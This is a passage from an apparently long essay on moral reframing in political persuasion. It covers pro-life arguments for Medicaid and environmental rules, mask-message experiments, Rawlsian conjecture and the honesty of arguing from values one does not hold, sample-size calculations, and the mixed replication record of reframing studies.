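| Is the linking claim true? | Mercury harms the fetus, but the number at risk is uncertain | Yes, on strong evidence | Plausibly, if mothers can find doctors |
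| How much does the value justify? | Limits on pollutants that reach the unborn | HIV treatment, but perhaps not every group that delivers it | Care for mothers, but not for other poor adults |
| Can opponents claim the same value? | Yes, by separating life from quality of life | Yes, by pointing to abortion | Hardly |

The Medicaid argument was the closest to the argument against abortion. It concerned the same women and babies as the abortion law, which had given the state a new responsibility for them. The mercury campaign also concerned the unborn, but it asked conservatives to treat an industrial by-product as the same kind of threat as abortion.

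Republican legislators could also call the Medicaid policy their own. The mercury rule came from Obama's EPA and the disputed PEPFAR plan from Biden's State Department, so pro-life Republicans were asked to support Democratic administrations' policies. Mississippi's bill had a Republican author, Senator Kevin Blackwell, who said in the Magnolia Tribune that the state had taken the lead in protecting "the unborn, children, and now mothers". He could present the bill as continuing his party's work.

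Opponents of longer coverage had no good pro-life reply. They could object to the cost or the larger Medicaid program, but it is hard to argue that insuring a new mother endangers her child. Opponents of PEPFAR's renewal, however, could say that they were defending life themselves. An advocate can look for this problem in advance by asking whether a leading anti-abortion group could easily describe a vote for the policy as a vote against life. If so, the group will probably do it.

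Three cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most. The Medicaid extension was also a modest policy that doctors wanted, and it might have passed even if its supporters had not called it pro-life.

### What the mask experiments found

Researchers have tested appeals to other conservative values in messages about wearing masks against COVID-19. The most encouraging result comes from *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Kaplan and colleagues chose loyalty and liberty based on a preliminary survey, then randomly assigned conservatives to watch one of five videos of about three minutes. The control video did not mention the benefits of masks. The other four appealed to loyalty to community and country, to liberty, to science, or to all three. Participants answered 16 questions about masks after the video and again a week later.

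| Video | Beliefs against masks right afterward, compared with control | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Lower | Lower |
| All three combined | Lower | No clear difference |
| Liberty | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Science | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The liberty video appealed to a value its audience cared about by arguing that masks would prevent lockdowns. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that it failed because viewers who doubted that masks worked had no reason to believe that claim.

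The loyalty effect was small, with the choice of video explaining only about 2 percent of the variation in beliefs right after viewing. The preregistered tests found no effect on how often people said they wore masks in crowds, in public, or around family and friends. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for how much people liked their video, those who saw the loyalty video reported wearing masks more often around family and friends, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They recruited 848 people from an online panel that did not represent American conservatives as a whole, and only 597 remained after dropouts and exclusions.

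Luttrell and Trentadue found nothing comparable among conservatives. In the study Luttrell describes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, almost 750 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, read one of three messages in favor of masks. One appealed to harm and fairness, one presented masks as patriotic and as a defense against a virus that attacks the purity of the body, and one simply asked people to wear masks. Democrats found the harm and fairness message most persuasive and the patriotic one less persuasive than the plain request. Republicans rated all three about the same. Luttrell suggests that they may have been sick of the subject by then.

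The two studies are hard to compare. Kaplan and colleagues measured beliefs after a video, while Luttrell and Trentadue asked participants to rate how persuasive a short text was. That text also combined patriotism with purity, so a weak effect of one could have hidden a stronger effect of the other. *Persuading republicans and democrats to comply with mask wearing*, a much larger test, supports the skeptics. It compared seven messages, including patriotic duty and purity, among 4,931 people between October 2020 and January 2021. None of them significantly changed the attitudes, intentions or behavior of either party. By then the dispute over masks was months old, and people had heard their own side's view many times.

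*Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, tested reworded messages on conservative Christians to promote COVID-19 boosters and safe sex education. It found signs that the messages may sometimes increase anger and counter-arguing.

No published experiment seems to have tested the pro-life argument on mercury, PEPFAR or Medicaid. The nearest mask study, *Reducing mask resistance among white evangelical christians with value-consistent messages* (2021), gave some of its 1,212 participants a message about loving one's neighbor, a religious argument unrelated to abortion. The nearest Medicaid study, *Voter Support for Policies Associated With Child Health as National Campaign Priorities*, tested appeals to equity, loss and fairness for children's coverage, and the wording made no difference to Republicans or Democrats. Researchers could easily test the pro-life argument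 directly by giving abortion opponents that argument, the medical argument or no argument, asking them about a year of coverage for new mothers, and then showing half of each group a reply from an anti-abortion organization.

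## When the argument is honest and what it gives away

Governor Reeves opposes abortion, so when he called a year of Medicaid for new mothers part of a pro-life agenda, he was giving a reason he believed. A Mississippi doctor who supports abortion rights could have made the same argument to legislators, and it might have worked better than her own reasons. But they might have felt tricked if they later learned her views on abortion. Whether she may argue this way depends on what she tells them about herself and what she thinks of the value she is appealing to.

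### Reasoning from conjecture

In *Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997), the philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to argue from someone else's values, which he called conjecture. The speaker starts from what she believes is the other person's doctrine and tries to show him that he can support a just constitution, despite what he might think. In a declaration, by contrast, she explains how her own doctrine leads her to support such a constitution. Rawls didn't count either as public reason, the practice of justifying laws to fellow citizens with reasons they could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy, but he thought both could strengthen it. He also let citizens bring their religious doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that they eventually gave sufficient political reasons for the same conclusion.

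Rawls's example is religious toleration. A nonbeliever might tell a believer that freedom for other faiths is one of "the limits God sets to our liberty". The nonbeliever offers this as something the believer could say without giving up any of his faith, and doesn't claim that it is true.

Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain their intentions and state that they do not assert the premises they argue from. He thought of the exchange as clearing up a misunderstanding, perhaps the speaker's as much as the listener's.

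Rawls wanted to win people over to constitutional democracy, but moral reframing usually has a more modest goal, such as winning votes for a clinic. His conditions are also stricter than most campaigns would accept, since sponsors seldom say in an advertisement that they reject its premise.

### Insincerity and presumption

Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defended conjecture in a 2012 article against three objections: that the speaker is insincere, that outsiders who reinterpret a doctrine practice a kind of cultural imperialism, and that they lack the authority to say what the doctrine requires. According to *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a summary of his work from his law school, he also argues that officials who justify their decisions insincerely disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public debate. This is compatible with his defense of conjecture because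 an open conjecture, such as "I'm not a Christian, but I think your scripture asks this of you," contains no false statement.

*Motive Matters* sets out a looser standard, under which a speaker's private beliefs are irrelevant as long as the public can share the reasons he gives. This is partly right, since an argument is equally good whoever makes it. But listeners rarely judge the argument alone. A legislator who hears that longer coverage will save mothers' lives probably can't check the medical evidence himself, so he relies partly on the doctor, and he can't tell how far to trust her if he doesn't know what she wants.

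Presumption is harder to avoid. The political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens accept that an outsider can reason from conjecture honestly, but they expect listeners to suspect him of bending their doctrine toward the conclusion he wants. Listeners may also find it arrogant when a politician tells lifelong believers what their religion really means. Disclosure can make this worse. A speaker who says that a belief is false, but would support his policy if it were true, is being honest but may sound as if he is humoring his audience.

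Clayton and Stevens would therefore leave most of this work to people who share the faith. Their example, taken from Rawls, is Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, a Muslim scholar who argues that Islamic law, read through Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca, supports constitutional democracy. He presents this as the correct reading of his own religion, so he doesn't need to tell his audience that he is arguing from beliefs he doesn't hold.

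Clayton and Stevens report Schwartzman's answers to the charge that outsiders lack authority. An outsider can study the doctrine and show his credentials. If believers reply that no outsider could ever understand their view, then that view is hardly a suitable basis for laws that also bind outsiders. That is a fair answer in principle, but it will not make a suspicious congregation friendlier.

Wong (2019), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, thinks that Clayton and Stevens are too pessimistic. He argues that a speaker's views make him disingenuous only when he conceals them. Wong therefore asks speakers to disclose their beliefs and be ready to change them. His example is a speech that Senator Bernie Sanders gave in September 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian school. Sanders, a secular Jew then running for president, quoted the Golden Rule from Matthew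 and a line from Amos about justice, and argued that Christians should find great income inequality intolerable. He told the audience of about 12,000 that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible.

Wong cites press reports that some students appreciated Sanders's sincerity and a few became supporters. A handful of quotations can't show what the thousands of other students thought, and Wong concedes that admitting to being an outsider may weaken an argument. Clayton and Stevens add that Christians probably saw less bias in Sanders than they would have in an atheist or a Muslim, because Judaism and Christianity are closely related. In *The limits of conjecture*, Badano and Nuti also criticize conjecture as a tool of persuasion, specifically for countering radicalization.

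The two sides largely agree about what an honest speaker must do but disagree about whether listeners will believe him, and neither offers systematic evidence.

### What people do when offered the choice

Feinberg and Willer's writing tests left it unclear whether people who don't reframe fail to think of it or object to it. To distinguish between these explanations, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, gave people a message that was already reframed. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for conservatives in their area and to choose between two environmental messages of similar content and length. The liberal message emphasized harm, including harm to poor communities, and blamed "greedy corporations". The reframed one appealed to loyalty, authority and purity.

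In all, 182 people, or 73 percent, chose the reframed message. This suggests that most people who don't reframe their arguments haven't thought of it. Feinberg and Willer's earlier figures, for an argument about same-sex marriage, imply that a smaller share of liberals, about half, were willing to reframe.

Participants then rated how far each of two motives explained their choice. One was effectiveness and the other was authenticity, the wish to stay true to their own beliefs and values. People who cared more about effectiveness tended to choose the reframed message, and people who cared more about authenticity tended to refuse it. Each extra point for authenticity on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the liberal message by 1.53, and each extra point for effectiveness multiplied them by 0.61. So for someone with a 27 percent chance of choosing the liberal message, the average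 in the study, one more point for authenticity raises the chance to about 36 percent. One more point for effectiveness lowers it to about 18 percent. (The article describes these effects as changes of 60 and 38 percent in probability, which doesn't follow from its own odds ratios.)

Participants also rated how strongly they felt, or would feel, six feelings about using each message, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Three were positive (comfortable with themselves, content and sincere) and three were negative (dishonest, impure and disgusted with themselves).

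| Average rating | People who chose the liberal message | People who chose the reframed message |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about the liberal message | 3.75 | 3.27 |
| Positive feelings about the reframed message | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Negative feelings about the liberal message | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Negative feelings about the reframed message | 1.32 | 1.28 |

Even people who chose the reframed message felt slightly better about the one they rejected. But the negative ratings were all close to the minimum, so few participants felt that using conservative language would morally taint them.

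Participants' written comments show how differently they saw the same act. One who chose the reframed message wrote that not being a conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". Another thought the important thing was whether people were "effectively convinced". A third chose it out of contempt, writing that conservatives don't care about poor communities and probably applaud their suffering. One who refused suspected that the patriotic message might work better in some places but found it "too disingenuous".

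The study covers one issue and an unrepresentative sample of one side, and nobody had to face a real audience. People gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying an instinctive choice. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla warn that 73 percent may be too high for real life. They also found that how closely people identified with environmentalists did not predict their choice, so commitment to a cause doesn't seem to decide which option people choose.

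### One argument, four speakers

The comments suggest that the honesty of a reframed argument depends on the speaker's attitude toward the value it appeals to. Suppose a state bill would pay to settle 1,000 Afghan refugees, 300 of whom are American troops' interpreters and the interpreters' families. Someone argues for the bill at a veterans' club. The value premise is that you stand by people who served beside you, and the linking claim is that these refugees served beside American troops.

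**The speaker holds the value.** A retired sergeant can say "We owe these people" without a disclaimer. He may also have a religious reason for supporting the bill, but he can leave it out, since nobody lists every reason for a vote. He would mislead the club only if he said the debt to interpreters was his sole reason.

**She respects the value without holding it.** A Quaker pacifist admires soldiers' loyalty to one another but thinks refugees have a claim on us because they are in danger, whoever they worked for. She can use Rawls's method almost unchanged: "I don't believe in war, and I'd help these families anyway. But you say you don't leave people behind, and some of these people served with you." Disclosing her own view in one sentence may even help her, because the club can see that she isn't pretending.

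**The speaker is indifferent to the value.** A consultant working for a refugee agency chose the argument because it did well in a poll, and he has no opinion about what soldiers owe their interpreters. He should say who is paying him and put the argument conditionally ("if you think that service creates an obligation, this bill meets part of it"). He can't honestly say "we" or claim that the cause has always moved him. He is still asserting that the bill would help people who served. His listeners have no other reason to think he checked this, so he should give evidence, such as how many of the refugees worked for American forces.

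Suppose an activist believes it is unjust to rank refugees by their service to an army. To be fully open, she would have to say, "I think you're wrong to choose refugees this way, but if you do, support this bill." Rawls's conditions allow her to say this, but Clayton and Stevens expect such statements to backfire. If she leaves out the first half, the veterans will believe she agrees with a principle she rejects. If next year's bill covers refugees with no military connection, the veterans may also reject it for the reason she gave them. She would do better to argue from concern for the families' safety, which she shares with many veterans, and leave the argument about service to the sergeant.

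Some psychologists argue that loyalty, authority and purity should not count as moral values, because people who endorse them strongly also tend to score high on right-wing authoritarianism. On that view, many progressive speakers would be in the activist's position. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla answer that these values are not immoral in themselves, and that whether an appeal to them is moral depends on the context and the actions it supports. This answer is more useful to an advocate than a judgment on the whole category, because one can endorse the loyalty of standing by an interpreter without endorsing the loyalty of covering up for a soldier who beat a prisoner.

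### Lakoff's objection

The linguist George Lakoff objects to borrowing the other side's language even when the speaker is candid. In his account, political words call up a whole outlook, and repeating them strengthens it. His best-known example is "tax relief", which presents taxes as an affliction, so a Democrat who promises his own version helps spread the Republican view of taxes. On this reasoning, an appeal to military loyalty might win the vote on Afghan refugees while encouraging the audience to sort all immigrants into friends and enemies.

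Other critics, including Ettelbrick and Warner on marriage and Gottschalk and Aviram on prisons, have said that borrowed reasons distort the policy. Lakoff objects more broadly that these reasons also affect what the listener thinks about other issues.

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla mention Lakoff's worry but don't think it should stop research on reframing. They reply that most people who call themselves conservative don't hold firmly conservative views on every issue, and that on some policies the two sides are not far apart. Most listeners therefore have no complete conservative ideology for an appeal to patriotism to awaken. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if Lakoff is right, listeners with mixed views are the ones whom repeated conservative language could move toward conservatism.

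Nobody appears to have tested the objection directly. A test would randomly assign conservatives to read the loyalty argument for refugees, an argument from care, or nothing, and then ask about other subjects such as border enforcement and military spending. If Lakoff is right, readers of the loyalty argument should become more conservative on those subjects. The usual experiments measure only views on the policy in the message, so their positive results don't count against him. A single reading would be a weak test, though, because he is concerned with repetition over years.

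The historical cases are only suggestive. Right on Crime kept using tough-on-crime language, and Louisiana shortened sentences but later lengthened them again. Lakoff could cite this in his favor, but the rise in murders and a change of governor explain it at least as well. The dispute over mercury points the other way, since the Family Research Council and its allies evidently did not believe that environmentalists were helping them by adopting the term "pro-life".

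Avoiding a value also has a drawback. If advocates for refugees don't use patriotic language, conservatives will still hear it, but only from other people. Lakoff's objection therefore matters most for words that already contain the opponent's conclusion, like "tax relief", and less for broad values such as loyalty, whose application people still dispute. The Quaker can talk about standing by interpreters without calling other refugees "invaders".

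### Before the message goes out

An advocate can put four questions to a draft.

1. **Could you say it before both audiences?** Picture your own supporters sitting next to the people you want to persuade, or send the draft to one person from each group. The sergeant's speech would sound odd to volunteers at a refugee charity, but nothing in it would contradict what they had heard from him. Emphasis and vocabulary can change between audiences, but what you say you believe and want must stay the same. The test also applies to what goes unsaid. The conservative prison reformers whom liberal foundations funded believed their own arguments, so their words would have passed. But they and their funders kept the cooperation quiet, which suggests that they were less sure about the money. The test can't catch everything, because a shameless speaker will say anything to anyone.

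2. **Have you been clear about whose value it is?** Look for "we", "our" and "I believe", and check that each is true. If the value isn't yours, one sentence saying so is usually enough. If you can't bring yourself to write that sentence, you may be the wrong person to make the argument.

3. **Does it hide the policy's real scope?** All four speakers could fail this one, including the sergeant. A speech only about interpreters lets the veterans think that the bill is for interpreters, when 700 of the 1,000 refugees have no such connection. He can say, "About a third of them worked with us. The rest are families in danger, and I think we should take them too." He may lose some votes by saying it. But a legislator who learns the numbers after voting has reason to distrust him on the next bill.

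4. **Would you drop the cause if the linking claim proved false?** Suppose it turns out that only ten of the refugees worked with American forces. The activist would still support the bill, and so would the Quaker. That isn't dishonest, since people often have several reasons for a position, but it means that neither has much incentive to look hard for the error. Someone who answers no should have a person with less at stake check the claim, and should tell the audience what her own reason is. She may keep the cause if the claim fails, but she has to stop using the argument.

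## How much reworded messages persuade in experiments

An honest argument from the other side's values may not change anyone's mind. Researchers have tested reworded messages since the early 2010s, with results ranging from gains of more than ten points on a 100-point scale to none. With one important exception, the large gains come from studies of a few hundred people, and larger studies have found small effects or none.

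### Four experiments from 2015

The best-known evidence for moral reframing comes from four experiments that Feinberg and Willer published with their two writing tests. Participants read an article of roughly 260 to 350 words and then rated a policy from 1 to 5. Feinberg and Willer wrote the articles using a published dictionary of words that signal each moral foundation, such as "unjust" for fairness and "unclean" for purity, and ran pilot tests to check that each article conveyed the intended value.

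- On universal health care, 258 people read either that health coverage is a basic right (fairness) or that leaving people uninsured means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans (purity).
- On military spending, 306 people read either that the military unites the country and keeps it the greatest in the world (loyalty and authority) or that it helps disadvantaged people achieve equal standing (fairness).
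- On same-sex marriage, 261 people read that all citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness), that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans (loyalty), or a history of skiing.
- On making English the official language, 278 people read either that the law would help immigrants find better jobs and avoid discrimination (fairness) or a history of neckties.

The table converts the gains among likely opponents to a scale from 0 to 100, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

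| Cause | Audience | Gain over the usual argument | Gain over an unrelated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | 10 (1 to 18) | Not tested |
| Military spending | Liberals | 13 (5 to 22) | Not tested |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | 15 (5 to 25) | 13 (1 to 26) |
| Official English | Liberals | Not tested | 11 (2 to 19) |

The health care article argued for universal coverage, but the first row shows support for the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the 2010 law. Support for universal coverage rose by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance.

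A reworded message could do better than the usual argument just because the usual argument put opponents off, so only the last column shows whether a message is better than no message. The health care and military experiments cannot rule this out, but the marriage experiment does. Conservatives who read its equal-rights article were about as supportive as those who read about skiing, so that article had no measurable effect on them, while the patriotic article raised their support.

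The marriage result is therefore the most useful of the four, but it is imprecise. The interval for the gain over the skiing article runs from barely above zero to about 26 points. Each version averaged fewer than 90 readers, many of them liberals.

The table's results for "conservatives" are predictions from a statistical model that Feinberg and Willer fitted to all participants' answers, not averages for a group of conservatives. Each prediction is for a person one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. On a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, that person scored 4.9 in the marriage experiment and 4.7 in the health care experiment. So the table mostly describes people slightly right of center, who are easier to persuade than committed opponents.

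Three of the experiments examined why the messages worked. Liberals who read that the military helps disadvantaged people were 16 points more likely to agree that it promotes fairness, which is the linking claim, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support for military spending. In the marriage experiment, conservatives said that the patriotic article resonated with their values more than the equal-rights article did, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater support. In the official English experiment, Feinberg and Willer measured how much each person cared about fairness instead of inferring it from their politics. The article raised support by about 12 points among people who cared about fairness more than most and had no clear effect on those who cared about it less. All three results fit the idea that these messages persuade people by appealing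 to their values. The military and marriage results are weaker evidence, because readers who come to support a policy for some other reason may also start to describe it as fair, or the article as close to their values.

The patriotic article may also have reduced support among liberals. Those who read it supported same-sex marriage about 11 points less than liberals who read the equal-rights article, a barely statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from liberals who read about skiing.

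### A progressive candidate with patriotic principles

The exception to the pattern of small studies is *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023). Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer told participants about Scott Miller, an invented Democrat running for president in 2020 who supported a jobs program, public support for health coverage, a higher minimum wage and paid parental leave. They varied the principles behind his platform. In the liberal version, Miller spoke of "economic justice, fairness, and compassion." In the conservative version, he spoke of "hard work, loyalty to our country, and the freedom to forge your own path." In a technical version, he talked about growth and employment.

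The first experiment had 2,443 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Conservatives rated their support for Miller 13 points higher on a 100-point scale after the conservative version than after the liberal one (interval 9 to 17). The second experiment was preregistered and used a nationally representative probability sample of about 1,700 people. The gain among conservatives was 10 points (interval 6 to 15). Moderates also preferred the conservative version, by 5 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, and the wording made no significant difference to liberals as a whole. However, people on the far left and strong Democrats showed some sign of preferring the liberal version, which would matter in a primary.

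In the first experiment, a control group read only Miller's platform and some basic information about American elections. Conservatives in this group rated him about the same as those who read the liberal version, so the 13-point difference was again a gain, not a result of the liberal version lowering his rating. Voelkel and colleagues dropped the control group from the second experiment to save money, so its 10-point difference could include some harm from the liberal version, though the first experiment makes this unlikely.

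The language mattered more than how far left the platform was. Some participants read that Miller wanted a minimum wage of $9.50 and others that he wanted $12.00, with similar differences in his other policies. The more progressive platform gained him 4 points in the first experiment and had no clear effect in the second.

A conservative who moves 13 points on the slider, from 15 to 28, still opposes Miller, so a 13-point gain does not mean that 13 percent of voters changed sides. Voelkel and colleagues also asked people to choose between Miller and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, conservatives' odds of choosing Miller were 1.7 times as high after the conservative version as after the liberal one. If 10 percent of them would have chosen him after the liberal version, about 16 percent would have done so after the conservative one. In the second experiment, the conservative version helped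 Miller against Trump in the sample as a whole, but it did not clearly help more among conservatives than among liberals. The researchers suggest they may have had too few people for that test.

These are strong results for a survey experiment, but they concern a man nobody had heard of. When Miller praises tradition and loyalty, conservatives learn something about him, and may conclude that he is an unusual Democrat who will stand up to his party, an explanation the researchers consider. Conservatives learn much less from the same words about same-sex marriage or climate policy, on which they already have opinions.

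Real candidates also differ less in their language than the two versions of Miller did. Voelkel and colleagues counted moral words in 144 presidential debates since 2000 and estimated that about 59 percent of a progressive candidate's moral words come from the binding foundations, compared with about 65 percent of a conservative's. A progressive politician who already uses many such words in debates probably has less to gain from patriotic language than Miller did.

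### Replications on the environment

Researchers have tested moral reframing most often on the environment. In 2013 Feinberg and Willer reported that conservatives supported environmental laws more after an appeal to purity than after an appeal to harm or an unrelated text. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty reported the same year that appeals to the binding values of loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effect lasted over 14 weeks. In 2016 Wolsko and colleagues found that environmental messages based on the binding values narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

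The 2016 result did not replicate in two preregistered studies reported in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026). Conservative wording did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions in either study. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classifies this replication as failed and lists no other attempt to repeat the 2016 study.

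Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested the three binding values separately. They wrote one environmental message each for loyalty, authority and purity, and checked with 96 American adults that each conveyed its value. In the main experiment, with 705 adults, none of the three did better than a control message that also argued for the environment. The experiment shows that the binding values added nothing detectable to an environmental appeal, but it is weaker evidence on whether the appeals were better than no message. The researchers recommend that campaigns consider conservatives' other values and political identity as well as the moral wording.

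Other attempts have had mixed results.

- *Green and Good*, whose matched climate messages did not increase support for policies, tested all five foundations.
- *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes*, a 2025 study of 699 people in Turkey, reproduced part of Feinberg and Willer's 2013 result. Its appeal to care was ineffective, possibly because the participants came from a more collectivist culture than Americans do.
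- Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, examined a different way of tailoring messages to conservatives, which compares today's environment with the past instead of the future. In two large replications, the advantage was limited and inconsistent.
- *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2025 study in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

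The largest test is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many messages at once in the same population. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, had a journal review their plan before they collected the data. The team included Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko, whose own findings were being tested. The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. It then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

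The purity appeal may have been among the better messages. ScienceUpFirst's short public summary, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, describes a message about protecting the purity of American land as having a "large" effect, though the most successful message emphasized scientific agreement. "Large" here means about 4 points at most. The messages also worked about as well on Republicans as on Democrats. If the purity message did too, it is a decent climate message for everyone, but there is no sign that it worked by matching conservatives' values.

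### Pooling the studies

A single experiment can't show how an argument will fare with a new audience, but combining many shows how much the results vary. Sarkar and Coppock (2026) did this for a related question in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*. They obtained the original data from 43 studies in 26 papers and analyzed all of it in the same way. The messages were mostly Christian or Muslim and covered subjects such as immigration, climate change, health care, women's leadership and violence, in countries including the United States, Egypt and Kenya.

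| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect in points (standard error) | Typical variation between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.1 (0.8) | 3.6 |
| Religious message against a similar secular one | 14 | 0.9 (1.0) | 2.4 |
| Endorsement by a religious leader against none | 8 | 1.0 (1.3) | 2.8 |

None of the three averages is distinguishable from zero. Sarkar and Coppock also looked for stronger effects among people who belonged to the religion in the message and among those who were more devout. Only three of these 66 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce.

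Moral reframing assumes that an appeal to a value works best on people who hold it. If a biblical argument for welcoming refugees moves an atheist about as much as a churchgoer, its effect does not depend on the listener sharing the value. However, religion is a rough stand-in for a moral value. Many of the messages were also not aimed at opponents of a policy, and few resembled the arguments of American social conservatives.

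Some messages were also more persuasive than the average suggests. Estimated effects of religious messages ranged from 14 points in the wrong direction to 31 in the intended one, though the most extreme estimates came from small studies. A Hindu message against sectarianism in India had an effect of 11 points. In the United States, a Christian endorsement of same-sex marriage raised support by about 7 points. Sarkar and Coppock don't know why some messages did so much better than others, and conclude only that a large effect in one place is a poor guide to the effect in another.

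Research on message matching, the broader practice of fitting a message to its audience's traits, is more encouraging. In 2022 Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals and values, and found that matching helped on average. But these motives include far more than moral values, and matching an advertisement to what a shopper wants is easier than persuading a voter to change sides. When a study compares a matched message with a mismatched one, the difference also includes any harm from the mismatch.

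### How many people a campaign must survey

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether its reworded message beats no message among conservatives. It will survey two groups of equal size and ask both to rate the policy from 0 to 100. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect the campaign wants to detect, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings are spread. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of size d at 80 percent. Sarkar and Coppock give their average effects in both points and standard deviations, and dividing the first by the second implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 points.

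For an effect of 10 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 900 ÷ 100, or about 141 people in each group. For an effect of 2 points, it gives 2 × 7.84 × 900 ÷ 4, or about 3,530. An effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

The campaign needs even more people if it asks only whether they support the policy, because a yes-or-no answer contains less information than a rating. The last column below assumes that 40 percent of the control group say yes.

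| Effect to detect | People per group, rating from 0 to 100 | People per group, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 141 | About 385 |
| 2 points | About 3,530 | About 9,480 |

These numbers are for conservatives only. If a third of the people in an ordinary survey are conservative, the campaign must interview about 21,000 adults to find the 7,060 conservatives it needs for the 2-point test with ratings. To show that the message works 2 points better on conservatives than on liberals, it would need about 28,000 people, half of them conservative, because it would have to estimate an effect in each group and the errors in both estimates add up.

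The campaign can use a smaller sample if it asks people to rate the policy before they read anything, then compares how much each group changed, adjusting for the first rating. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, it needs about 1,270 people per group instead of 3,530. But people who have just given an answer may want to stick to it.

A two-point effect may still be worth detecting. If a message raised support for a policy from 40 to 42 percent among a million conservatives, 20,000 more of them would support it. A campaign that can afford to interview only 300 people can detect large effects but may miss small ones, so a null result would not prove that the message failed.

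If half of Kim, Hammond and Milfont's 705 participants were conservative, each of the four messages had about 88 conservative readers. If their answers were spread as assumed here, the study would probably have detected a gain of 13 points but could easily have missed one of 4. It is good evidence against effects as large as those in the 2015 experiments, but weak evidence against the smaller ones in the climate megastudy.

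### Why the results disagree

**Publication bias** is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results and leave the rest unpublished. It matters most for small studies. In Feinberg and Willer's marriage experiment, the difference between the patriotic article and the skiing article had a standard error of about 6 points on the 100-point scale, so a gain below about 12 would not have been significant. They found a gain of 13. If the true gain were 3 points, a study of this size could find a significant gain only when chance made it look at least four times as large. Anyone who read only the significant studies would then overestimate the effect, even if everyone had been honest.

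Several of the 2015 results only just reached significance, so this explanation is plausible for them. It doesn't account for the Miller experiments, which were large and, in the second case, preregistered. Sarkar and Coppock found no sign of publication bias in their tests, but they did find selective reporting. Almost a third of the estimates they calculated had not appeared in the original papers, and 64 percent of the papers' abstracts claimed a positive effect although most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

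Supporters of moral reframing will prefer to explain its failures by weak wording, which is hard to rule out. A message may mention loyalty without giving a convincing reason why loyalty requires a carbon tax. Kim, Hammond and Milfont checked that readers recognized the value in each message, but readers can recognize a value and still doubt the claim linking it to the policy. However, the climate megastudy used the best-known messages in the field, and some of the people who invented them were on the team. Unless supporters say in advance what a good message looks like, they can blame every failure on wording, and no experiment could count against the technique.

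**Changed times** could also matter. The favorable environmental studies date from 2013 to 2016, and the failed replications from 2023 onward, after years of further argument over climate policy. By then, people may have settled their views and learned to recognize persuasion. But the later studies were also larger or more strictly planned, so it is hard to tell whether the times or the methods explain the different results. The Miller experiments, which began in 2018, suggest that the age of the dispute matters more than the date. Miller was new to his audience, but most Americans had heard both sides by the time researchers tested mask messages or the recent climate messages.

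Messages may so often move both parties alike because **the parties' values differ less than assumed**. Reinero and colleagues found that most people on both sides put care first. In Feinberg and Willer's official English experiment, conservatives cared less about fairness than liberals did, but politics accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in one measure of this concern and only about 6 percent in another. An advocate who guesses people's values from their politics will often be wrong, which shrinks the message's average effect. This explanation fits the religious studies less well, since those researchers knew who was devout and still found no difference.

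Publication bias and how long an issue has been disputed together probably explain most of the pattern. If so, rewording a message should gain a few points at best on an issue people have argued about for years, and more for a candidate or proposal they are meeting for the first time. This is a guess from a handful of studies, and the large variation in Sarkar and Coppock's results is a reason to treat it as tentative.

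### How far the test messages are from the historical arguments

The messages in these experiments share a vocabulary with the arguments that advocates have used in politics, but they are often different arguments.

| Cause | A message researchers tested | An argument advocates made |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Marriage makes couples more settled and more likely to look after each other |
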